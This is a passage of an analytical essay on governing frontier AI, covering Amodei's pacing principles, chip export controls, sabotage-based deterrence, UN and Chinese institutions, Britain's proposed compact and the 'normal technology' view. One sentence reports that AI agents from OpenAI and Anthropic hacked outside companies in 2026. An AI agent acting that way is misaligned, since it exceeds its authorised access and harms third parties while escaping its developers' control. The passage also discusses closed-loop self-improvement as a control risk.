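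- **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, as some bank supervisors do.
- **A speed limit.** After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later ones.
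- **Pacing the frontier.** The law would moderate how fast AI advances across the whole industry.

The principles need legal force because, as Amodei says, a single company that defected could put the public at risk. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the prospects of a bill. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes. One of the principles, embedded evaluation, has some support in the White House. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general) advocated similar steps.

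Anthropic has started to apply parts of the plan to itself. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, and it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models.

The speed limit is the easiest principle to check against Amodei's own target. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put his suggested wait of 60 to 90 days into the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait by 37 days. Research slows only a little during each wait because the company keeps using its previous AI model, which is nearly as good. The numbers depend on one model of an unprecedented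 process, but the mechanism is plausible. Four months is only a third of the shorter delay Amodei hoped for, so most of the extra time would have to come from the fifth principle.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the whole approach is too timid. In September he compared Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the driver's reduced speed from 50 kilometres an hour to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

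Amodei rejects stopping AI development as "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He also thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because studying alignment with the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

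The first reason is strong against a pause by American companies alone, but much weaker against the kind of halt Scher and colleagues propose, which would stop China too. To oppose such a halt, Amodei has to rely on the difficulty of checking whether China complied, which he does stress, or on his confidence that alignment is achievable. Scher and colleagues don't share that confidence, and the choice between pacing and halting depends largely on who is right about it.

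### The company in the race

Amodei warns about the race while running Anthropic, one of the companies leading it. Häggström calls the race towards self-improving AI and superintelligence extraordinarily dangerous, and points out that Anthropic is competing in it, mainly against OpenAI.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted in September that Anthropic was asking for a slower race while winning it. He added that the company was preparing to sell shares and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. He granted that Amodei might be sincere but did not want the industry to regulate itself. Anthropic also has ties to one of the rival governments, the United States. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, mentions reports from June that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside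 the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations.

Amodei answers with a "race to the top", in which a successful company that takes precautions can lead others to do the same. He says Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The leaders of OpenAI and SpaceX also responded favourably to his September essay, which is some evidence of influence, though praise commits them to little.

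The argument is weakest on whether Anthropic needs to be in front to have this influence. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company in second place can still lead by example, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason to doubt the bargain, since Anthropic pushes its competitors to move faster as well as more safely. He considers even Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it lost confidence in safety, but the company making that judgement would have a great deal to lose by stopping.

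Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to prefer rules that outsiders enforce. Amodei says he wants such rules. That interest does not make the five principles bad, and they would bind Anthropic too. Some opponents of strong controls see the request for regulation itself as self-serving.

### Export controls on AI chips

Amodei would hold China back, mainly by denying it chips, so that the US could slow down without being overtaken. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. China already has skilled engineers, data and cheap energy, and the US government can do little about these.

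An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sells a listed product abroad. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences to sell China equipment for making advanced chips, and AI chips above certain performance levels. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan and elsewhere with American technology. The original limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with others, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. The department restricted sales of the H800 as well in October 2023.

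Trump then loosened the policy. After a summit with Xi in late 2025, he said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the newest, and in January 2026 the government began to consider applications case by case. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report, attributes the decision partly to months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had also made a strategic argument for selling, saying in 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

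Few Nvidia H200 chips reached China at first. About ten Chinese companies had American approval to buy them by July, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial", according to ChinaTechNews' *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Kessler has pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to sources cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

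Beijing was another obstacle because it required its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that when ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, they had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, and that Chinese-made chips had already taken over much of the market. This is a problem for Lutnick's theory, because a government that sees dependence on American chips as a danger will not let its companies become addicted to them.

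Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips and related products in the quarter to 25 October. That would be something like 75,000 chips at roughly $31,000 each, the price implied by Scher and colleagues' figure for the similar H100. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the chips to China, but she did not explain why. Nvidia left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

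Congress now wants to limit the president's freedom to loosen the rules further. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that leaders needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The main one would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Amodei supports all three bills.

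The best evidence that export controls slow China is its shortage of chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produces only 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. According to written answers from a House hearing, published by U.S. Congress (2025), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has acknowledged that a lack of chips holds China back, and Chinese laboratories need up to four times as much computing power. Such an admission carries some weight because it is embarrassing, although a laboratory that has fallen behind may also want to blame its chips.

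The controls have not produced an equally wide gap between the models. American companies have far more computing power, but their models are only months ahead. Anthropic blames leaks in the controls. Prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because the law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. If these leaks and distillation explain the small gap, stricter rules could widen it considerably.

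But the same facts could mean that clever engineering makes up for some of the missing chips, in which case stricter rules would achieve less. Anthropic replies that discovering better methods takes many experiments, and therefore many chips. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei played down DeepSeek's cheap model, which he saw as part of an existing trend of falling costs. Nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls, so the evidence supports the claim that they slow China down but doesn't show by how much. Anthropic, which cites much of this evidence, benefits commercially when its Chinese competitors lack chips.

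**Whether the controls provoke the race**
*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the Chinese government's angry response to the bills in July. Some American supporters of the controls worry about the hostility around them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about chips but thinks Amodei's aggressively adversarial framing makes a good outcome less likely.

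Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main programmes for chip independence years before the controls. The controls therefore did not start China's drive, but they could still have strengthened it. A later section examines the separate question of what China's leaders intend for advanced AI.

The objection matters most if Washington ever wants a deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual agreement. The threat is useful in bargaining only if Washington would withdraw it in return for something. Amodei wants to keep export controls in place while talking to China, which leaves American negotiators with less to offer.

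His proposed coalition of democracies would share chips, AI's benefits and defence among its members, and would eventually admit any country that met its standards. One standard is rejecting AI-powered repression, which the Chinese Communist Party might well see as a demand to give up its hold on power.

### Deterrence without an agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) questions whether states would let a rival get far enough ahead in AI to dominate them. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw the rival close to dominance, and that the expectation of sabotage should deter states from trying to dominate. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after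 the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The threat applies to the United States as much as to China. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that America should remain competitive and keep AI chips away from terrorists and rogue states, but it opposes a Manhattan Project for AI because that would alarm China and invite attack. In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, America is one to two years ahead and pulling away. Anthropic expects such a lead to deter aggression, but by the paper's reasoning it might provoke sabotage.

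In principle, sabotage does not have to be reliable to work as a deterrent. In the first section's game with no shared danger, each state got 3 if both held back, and a state that raced alone got 4. Suppose the other state could wreck the racer's project with probability q, leaving the racer with 1. Racing alone would then be worth 4 − 3q on average. Once q is above one third, that is less than 3, so a state that expected its rival to hold back would hold back too. In practice, though, rivals have to notice the project in time, agree roughly on what would justify an attack, and be able to attack without starting a war.

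A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a lot of power and cooling and shows up in satellite pictures. Spies and employees who leak information can reveal more. But the building looks much the same from outside whether its computers are answering customers' questions or automating AI research. Companies also wait a while before releasing their strongest models. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek reportedly trained its latest model on chips it was not allowed to have, but such reports are more useful for assigning blame than for stopping the work.

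Better security would make this harder. Amodei wants companies to protect their algorithms and the internal numbers that make up a trained model, which is sensible if the aim is to stop theft. But China would then know less about what American companies were doing and have more reason to assume the worst. Embedded evaluators could reassure a rival, but only if governments found a way to share some of what the evaluators learned.

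A threat deters best when the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about a project that hands AI research over to AI entirely, since it could pull ahead very quickly. But companies automate research bit by bit. Amodei wrote in September that self-improvement was already starting to happen across the industry, and no state is known to have attacked a data centre in response. Rivals may have judged that no one had crossed a line yet, carried out undisclosed sabotage, not watched closely enough, or not believed the danger. Developers can learn little from the response so far about where the line is.

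A late response might also achieve little. A cyberattack that only disabled the newest model for two months might cause no more delay than Amodei's waiting period, since researchers would again carry on with the old one. To do more, the saboteur would have to strike repeatedly or destroy the computers.

**Controllable escalation.** *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of responses that runs from spying to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then open attacks on power or cooling systems, and finally missile strikes on data centres. Threats to use the lower steps are the most believable because those steps carry the least risk of war. But the damage they do is also the easiest to repair, and a victim that can't tell sabotage from an ordinary fault may not be deterred.

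The higher steps would do lasting damage, but Rendall and colleagues suspect that a nuclear power may never dare to take them against another. Data centres may also run ordinary businesses and public services, so the victim might see an attack meant as a limited warning as an assault on its economy. One reasonable reply is that nuclear deterrence has always depended on threats that leaders might not carry out, and that even a modest chance of losing a very expensive project could make a government hesitate. But leaders can recognise a nuclear explosion, whereas they might disagree about whether a piece of AI research was dangerous at all, and the side that thought it harmless would regard an attack on it as unprovoked.

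Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection of AI projects. These measures would make the threat clearer and war less likely. They would also require China and the United States to talk, agree on what counts as dangerous and let each other check, much as a treaty would.

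## The case for broad multilateral institutions that share AI's benefits

Most of the plans described so far leave the main decisions to a few governments. In Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the United States and China decide, and other states may join but not vote. Amodei's coalition would admit any country that met standards its founders had set. Supporters of broad multilateral institutions, which are open to all or most states, think rules made this way would lack legitimacy. They also expect such rules to work badly, because excluded countries would have little reason to help enforce them.

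The argument about legitimacy is that people exposed to a danger should have a say in how governments manage it. Spain's delegate made this argument to the UN General Assembly in early 2026, during a vote on a new scientific panel on AI. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* quotes the delegate as saying that AI makes countries depend on one another in a way that "demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself".

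American officials have given other countries some reason to worry. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States would put its best practices and values into AI and then "roll those out to the world". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes the remark and describes it as a bid to set global norms.

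Chinese experts disagree about how many countries need to be involved in AI governance. The newsletter aisafetychina summarised their views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank, argued that only China and the United States can lead the world towards an effective framework. These positions are compatible if the two powers start an agreement and then need other countries to sustain it.

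The leading AI powers would probably need other countries' cooperation to make limits on AI work. For example, Chinese companies reportedly use data centres in South-East Asia, where they could evade a limit on computing power if governments didn't enforce it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar problem by promising access to peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons. An AI version would offer states computing power, training and a vote in return for accepting limits.

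A country with cheap electricity, data centres or chip factories could bargain for a share of AI's benefits. Many of the poorest countries have none of these, and a great power would lose little by ignoring them. The case for including them therefore rests mostly on fairness. That case is weaker where a government with a seat in these institutions doesn't represent its people.

### What poorer countries want

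The first demand is for access to compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs. The UN panel found that the United States controls around three quarters of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 percent, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). That leaves about a tenth for the UN's other 191 members, including other rich countries.

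Most countries therefore have to choose between American systems, which they can only rent, and Chinese "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes this dependence and suggests that countries pool their computers and expertise. Brazil's national plan, for example, supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. An African initiative is developing models in African languages and will price its services in local currencies, which helps customers who can't easily get dollars. Projects like these could make useful local services affordable, but they are far too small to give their members frontier AI.

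Computers are of little use without people to run them and officials to regulate them. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. Poorer countries therefore ask for "capacity building", UN shorthand for training, equipment and institutions. Rich countries have sometimes planned without poorer ones. The Next Web (2026) noted in June that the G7, a group of rich democracies, had not consulted them about its "trusted partner" framework for AI.

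Poorer countries also face harms from technology they did not build. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) lists six: deadlier armed conflict, lasting dictatorship, mass manipulation, the erosion of local cultures, loss of control over the AI itself, and loss of the low-cost labour advantage on which many of these economies depend. A later section examines the evidence on jobs.

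Abungu and colleagues argue that advanced AI would do more damage where institutions are already weak. Africa had more than 50 conflicts between armed groups in 2017 alone, and better weapons or targeting could make such fighting worse. Myanmar is a precedent from an older technology. Less than 1 percent of its people had internet access in 2011, and roughly 44 percent did by 2020. Social media spread faster than any means of dealing with hate speech, and ethnic violence worsened as a result. The example shows that an imported technology can do great harm in a country that had no part in designing it. It is much weaker evidence of how likely the other harms are, for which the paper relies largely on expert predictions.

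The demands for access and protection can conflict. A government that receives computers and training to improve its hospitals can use some of them to watch its opponents, and armed groups can also use a powerful model that anyone can download. Offering AI as an online service would let the supplier block dangerous uses, but it would also leave countries dependent on a supplier that could cut them off, which these governments want to avoid. A fair bargain would have to include some guarantee of supply, and none of the institutions described below offers one.

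### The UN's advisers, panel and dialogue

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, which published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 took part in none. Its recommendations included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a global fund and a network for building capacity. It did not recommend an agency with powers to inspect and enforce, though it thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious.

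Governments included the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology, that same month. The General Assembly set their terms in August 2025, in a resolution it adopted without a vote. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

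The panel publishes one main report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but can't tell governments how to respond. It synthesises existing research and has no right to test models or enter laboratories, which means its knowledge of frontier AI depends heavily on what companies and national institutes choose to publish. It also has little money, because under the resolution the UN must support it from existing resources and voluntary donations.

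The United States opposed even this modest panel. It demanded a recorded vote on appointing the members and called the panel "an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", Digital Watch reports. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it suspected a Russian nominee of a conflict of interest. The result shows wide support for a UN role, but the country that leads in AI voted against the list.

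The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Besides the concentration of computing power, it described a lack of reliable ways to evaluate AI agents, the spread of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and the environmental costs of large data centres. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument around the world, most of them voluntary and adopted by companies. Few of these findings would surprise a specialist, but they are more useful to a small country's ministry, which may have no AI experts and would otherwise have to rely on American or Chinese advice.

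The panel presents its work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days that is open to all 193 UN members and to companies, researchers and campaigners. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. It resulted in a summary written by its two co-chairs, not a negotiated agreement. The summary's recurring themes were unequal access, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation.

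The meeting's main proposal was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing schemes without creating a world regulator. Costa Rica suggested a first stage by 2027. Chatham House thinks that stage could consist of shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways to report incidents. A small developer could then test a product once instead of paying for a separate certificate in each market, and a country that learned of a dangerous fault could warn others in a form they understood. But Chatham House accepts that the scheme can't impose binding limits on the United States or China.

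Tech Policy Press makes the harsher criticism that the UN's vision entrenches the concentration of power the panel warns about. The UN has moved faster on discussion than on sharing benefits. When the panel's report came out, Guterres was still promising to publish proposals "soon" for helping countries build capacity (United Nations, 2026).

The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, is more ambitious. Its co-chairs will hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The General Assembly may then decide, in the session starting that September, whether the panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

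### China's alternative

China says it supports the UN's work, and it has also founded its own organisation. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). He warned delegates, many from developing countries, about an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The plan calls for more computing infrastructure in poorer countries, open sharing of models, common safety standards and a leading role for the UN.

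No country formally joined for a year. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the signatories included Russia, Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more joined soon afterwards, making 37. In early August, the organisation had a permanent headquarters in Shanghai but was still settling its leadership and rules, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

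WAICO is independent of the UN, although Guterres attended the signing. Its founding agreement gives it a firmer legal basis than the UN panel or Dialogue, which exist only through a General Assembly resolution. But its purpose is narrower. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes it as an initiative to build infrastructure and skills in the global South, and notes that no major Western democracy has signed. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, reports that the launch came with an offer of 5,000 training places for people from developing countries.

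Free models and training help countries that can't afford American AI subscriptions, but the models may not stay free. Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories reported no official pressure to stop releasing them, but it also noted public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. If China did restrict them, WAICO's members would depend on Beijing for access much as other countries depend on Washington.

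**Sovereignty and repression**

Respect for national sovereignty is one of the action plan's guiding principles. In Chinese diplomacy, this means that each state may choose its own laws and political system without outside interference. Critics say this principle shields domestic repression. If a WAICO member used facial recognition to find and jail protesters, the other members could treat it as an internal matter. Several founding members, including Russia and Belarus, already imprison political opponents.

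China answers that the principle protects weak countries from strong ones. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says that AI suppliers should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate another country's public opinion or interfere in its affairs. It also opposes drawing "ideological lines" to keep countries from developing AI. China argues more generally that countries at different stages of development need different rules, and that Western governments use human rights as a pretext for interference.

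This is partly true, as Metternich's supervision of the Italian states shows. A small country also has good reason to fear foreign propaganda or a supplier that ignores its courts. But an answer about how states treat each other doesn't address the objection, which is about what a government does to its own people. Making suppliers obey local law does not protect citizens when that law permits the surveillance.

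The UN also rests on sovereign equality, but the General Assembly made human rights and human oversight of AI topics for the Global Dialogue. Governments can raise these issues there, though the Dialogue has no power to act on them. The Council of Europe's AI convention goes further by making human rights duties binding, as a later section explains.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain has chosen a smaller forum, the G20, which brings together 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. Prime Minister Andy Burnham took office in July 2026 and had proposed a G20 agreement on AI by September, with Britain as an honest broker, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November he gave the proposal a name, the Manchester Compact, and set out four principles:

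- people can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves good purposes such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham wants urgent action because he thinks AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He calls this "a dangerous tipping point" in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, but the leaders' summit is not until November, and Burnham has warned that waiting for it would be too slow, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute is therefore due to publish proposed international standards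 before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

The compact is mainly about keeping control of frontier AI, whereas much of the UN's programme concerns access and development. The compact's technical advice would also come from an institute that tests models itself, which the UN panel can't do. Britain has offered other countries the institute's expertise, which is a useful way to build their capacity, but Burnham's four principles include no promise of computing power. Most poor countries would also have no seat of their own. Those in Africa would have to speak mainly through the African Union, and many in Asia and Latin America would have no representative.

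A smaller group should find it easier to agree, and the G20 includes both the United States and China. On 2 September 2026 its ministers agreed on *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), a statement centred on productivity and growth. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), an opinion article, presented the ministers' work as America's answer to WAICO, although China's representatives had joined the consensus. The two countries can evidently agree to a text that promises growth, but joining the Manchester Compact would mean accepting outside checks.

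The day before the September meeting's outcome, a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to govern AI. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) pointed out that the G20 can't compel anyone, but that national governments often cite its language when they make their own rules. Burnham's compact might influence law that way, without a new institution. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and the tight timetable among the obstacles.

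Britain's claim to be an honest broker is also open to question. Chatham House thinks Britain is well placed for the role because it talks to both powers and has links with poorer countries through the Commonwealth. But Britain has signed Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, and Beijing may not regard a member as neutral.

### Breadth and strength

When more governments join an agreement, more of them can ask for exceptions. The UN's treatment of military AI is an example. An early June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing the Global Digital Compact. By 24 June, a revised draft stated that the resolution itself focused on non-military AI. The July version extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the General Assembly kept that wording in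 August.

This provision helped make the resolution acceptable to everyone, or at least did not prevent its adoption without a vote. The drafts don't show which governments wanted it. The drawback is considerable, because the two UN bodies designed to give every country a say on AI can't examine an arms race, one of the dangers that most require countries to restrain themselves together. Military questions go to other forums, including the talks on autonomous weapons, where decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them.

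The concession did not win lasting support from the United States, which voted against the panel's members about six months later. Large membership is also not the only reason for such exceptions. The Council of Europe's convention is binding and had far fewer negotiators, yet it too leaves out national defence. Great powers guard their military freedom in groups of any size, so moving from the UN to the G20 might not bring weapons into the discussion.

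The General Assembly could remove the exclusion when it reviews the two bodies. It can decide by vote, so the military powers would have no veto. But if they didn't cooperate, a panel studying military AI would have to work from public sources, and those powers could stay away from any discussion of its findings.

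## The case against strong international controls

People oppose strong international controls on AI for several independent reasons. Some expect AI to spread slowly enough that ordinary laws and better defences will be enough. Others suspect the leading companies of wanting rules that protect them from competitors. Others fear that a body able to stop AI development everywhere would be more dangerous than AI itself.

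### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that societies can manage AI much as they managed electricity and the internet. Both of those changed the world, so calling AI "normal" doesn't make it unimportant. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable either. The pair reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that might escape human control. They think people can stay in charge of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea.

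Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades, which would give governments time to deal with problems as they appear. After researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, companies have to build products with it, customers have to adopt them, and organisations have to change how they work. A hospital, for example, must test a new AI system, train its staff and satisfy regulators before it can rely on the system for diagnoses.

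This reasoning does not cover deliberate misuse, as *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) acknowledges. A criminal doesn't need to retrain a workforce before using AI to attack someone. For misuse, the paper argues that governments can't keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands for long. Nuclear non-proliferation was enormously costly but partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The methods for building AI are widely known, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open models, license each release and perhaps control where researchers could work. Even then, a discovery that made training much cheaper could make these controls ineffective.

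Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to build resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their main example is the early internet. Worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites. Defenders responded with faster repairs, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. Free tools have for years found software flaws far faster than any person can, and they have mostly helped defenders. Against biological attacks, governments could screen orders of synthetic genetic material and track dangerous substances. These measures would work whether or not the attacker had used AI.

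The history of encryption shows what can go wrong with strong controls. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back. Controls that kept encryption from criminals would also have kept it from everyone else, including the people who now use it to bank and shop online.

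These arguments still leave room for laws on present harms such as deepfakes and job losses, as Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, points out. In a talk, *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Asad Ramzan Ali of Vanderbilt University proposes requiring Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which control about two thirds of the cloud computing market, to serve competing AI developers on fair terms. Legislators similarly regulated American railways' prices when the railways carried 90 percent of the country's coal.

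### The normal-technology view after 2026

The forecast about slow effects has held up fairly well. When Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May, American unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Software engineering is a harder test because its companies adopt AI quickly. In September, Narayanan observed that AI now wrote nearly all the code at many companies, but they still needed engineers, contrary to what some people had expected. The companies were releasing software somewhat faster, but the benefit to users was unclear. This is good evidence that automating a task does not necessarily abolish the job, though it covers one profession over roughly a year.

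However, AI's abilities have grown so fast that the essay's reassurance is harder to accept. In May, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, mounting evidence that AI agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) that AI regularly makes breakthroughs in mathematics and that its cybersecurity abilities double every five months, which is more than fivefold growth in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor always distinguished invention from adoption, so fast invention doesn't refute them. But a school or power company that took a year to improve its defences would be prepared only for outdated attacks by the time it finished.

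In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside companies, which also weakens the claim about control. The agents did little damage, and ordinary security measures might have stopped them, but they came from two of the most experienced developers in the world, which had strong commercial reasons to contain them.

Narayanan has since stated the limits of his argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to AI researchers in Seoul, he defended the normal-technology view "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. He doubts that self-improving AI would suddenly put everyone out of work, because he thinks the main bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory. In his September note, though, he warned that people could lose control of AI through "full" self-improvement, a closed loop in which AI builds its successors without human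 checks. He called that loop a more important and practical target for regulation than computing power.

This concession gives supporters of a treaty their best reply, because the closed loop is what they most want to prevent. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, adds that effects that begin gradually may not stay gradual. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the essayist Dan Williams is unsure about the more dramatic forecasts but thinks it would be wrong to dismiss them when AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take them seriously. In *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists warns that waiting for definitive evidence may itself be risky.

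Resilience is also little help against an accident from which nobody can recover. If full self-improvement could cause one, a government that banned it at home would still be exposed to an accident at a laboratory abroad. The normal-technology view is therefore a strong argument against restricting access to ordinary AI abilities, but a much weaker one against a narrow agreement to ban full self-improvement. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that resilience requires legislators, agencies and thousands of local organisations to cooperate, and that the US government has so far done little to bring this about.

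### Rules that protect the leading companies

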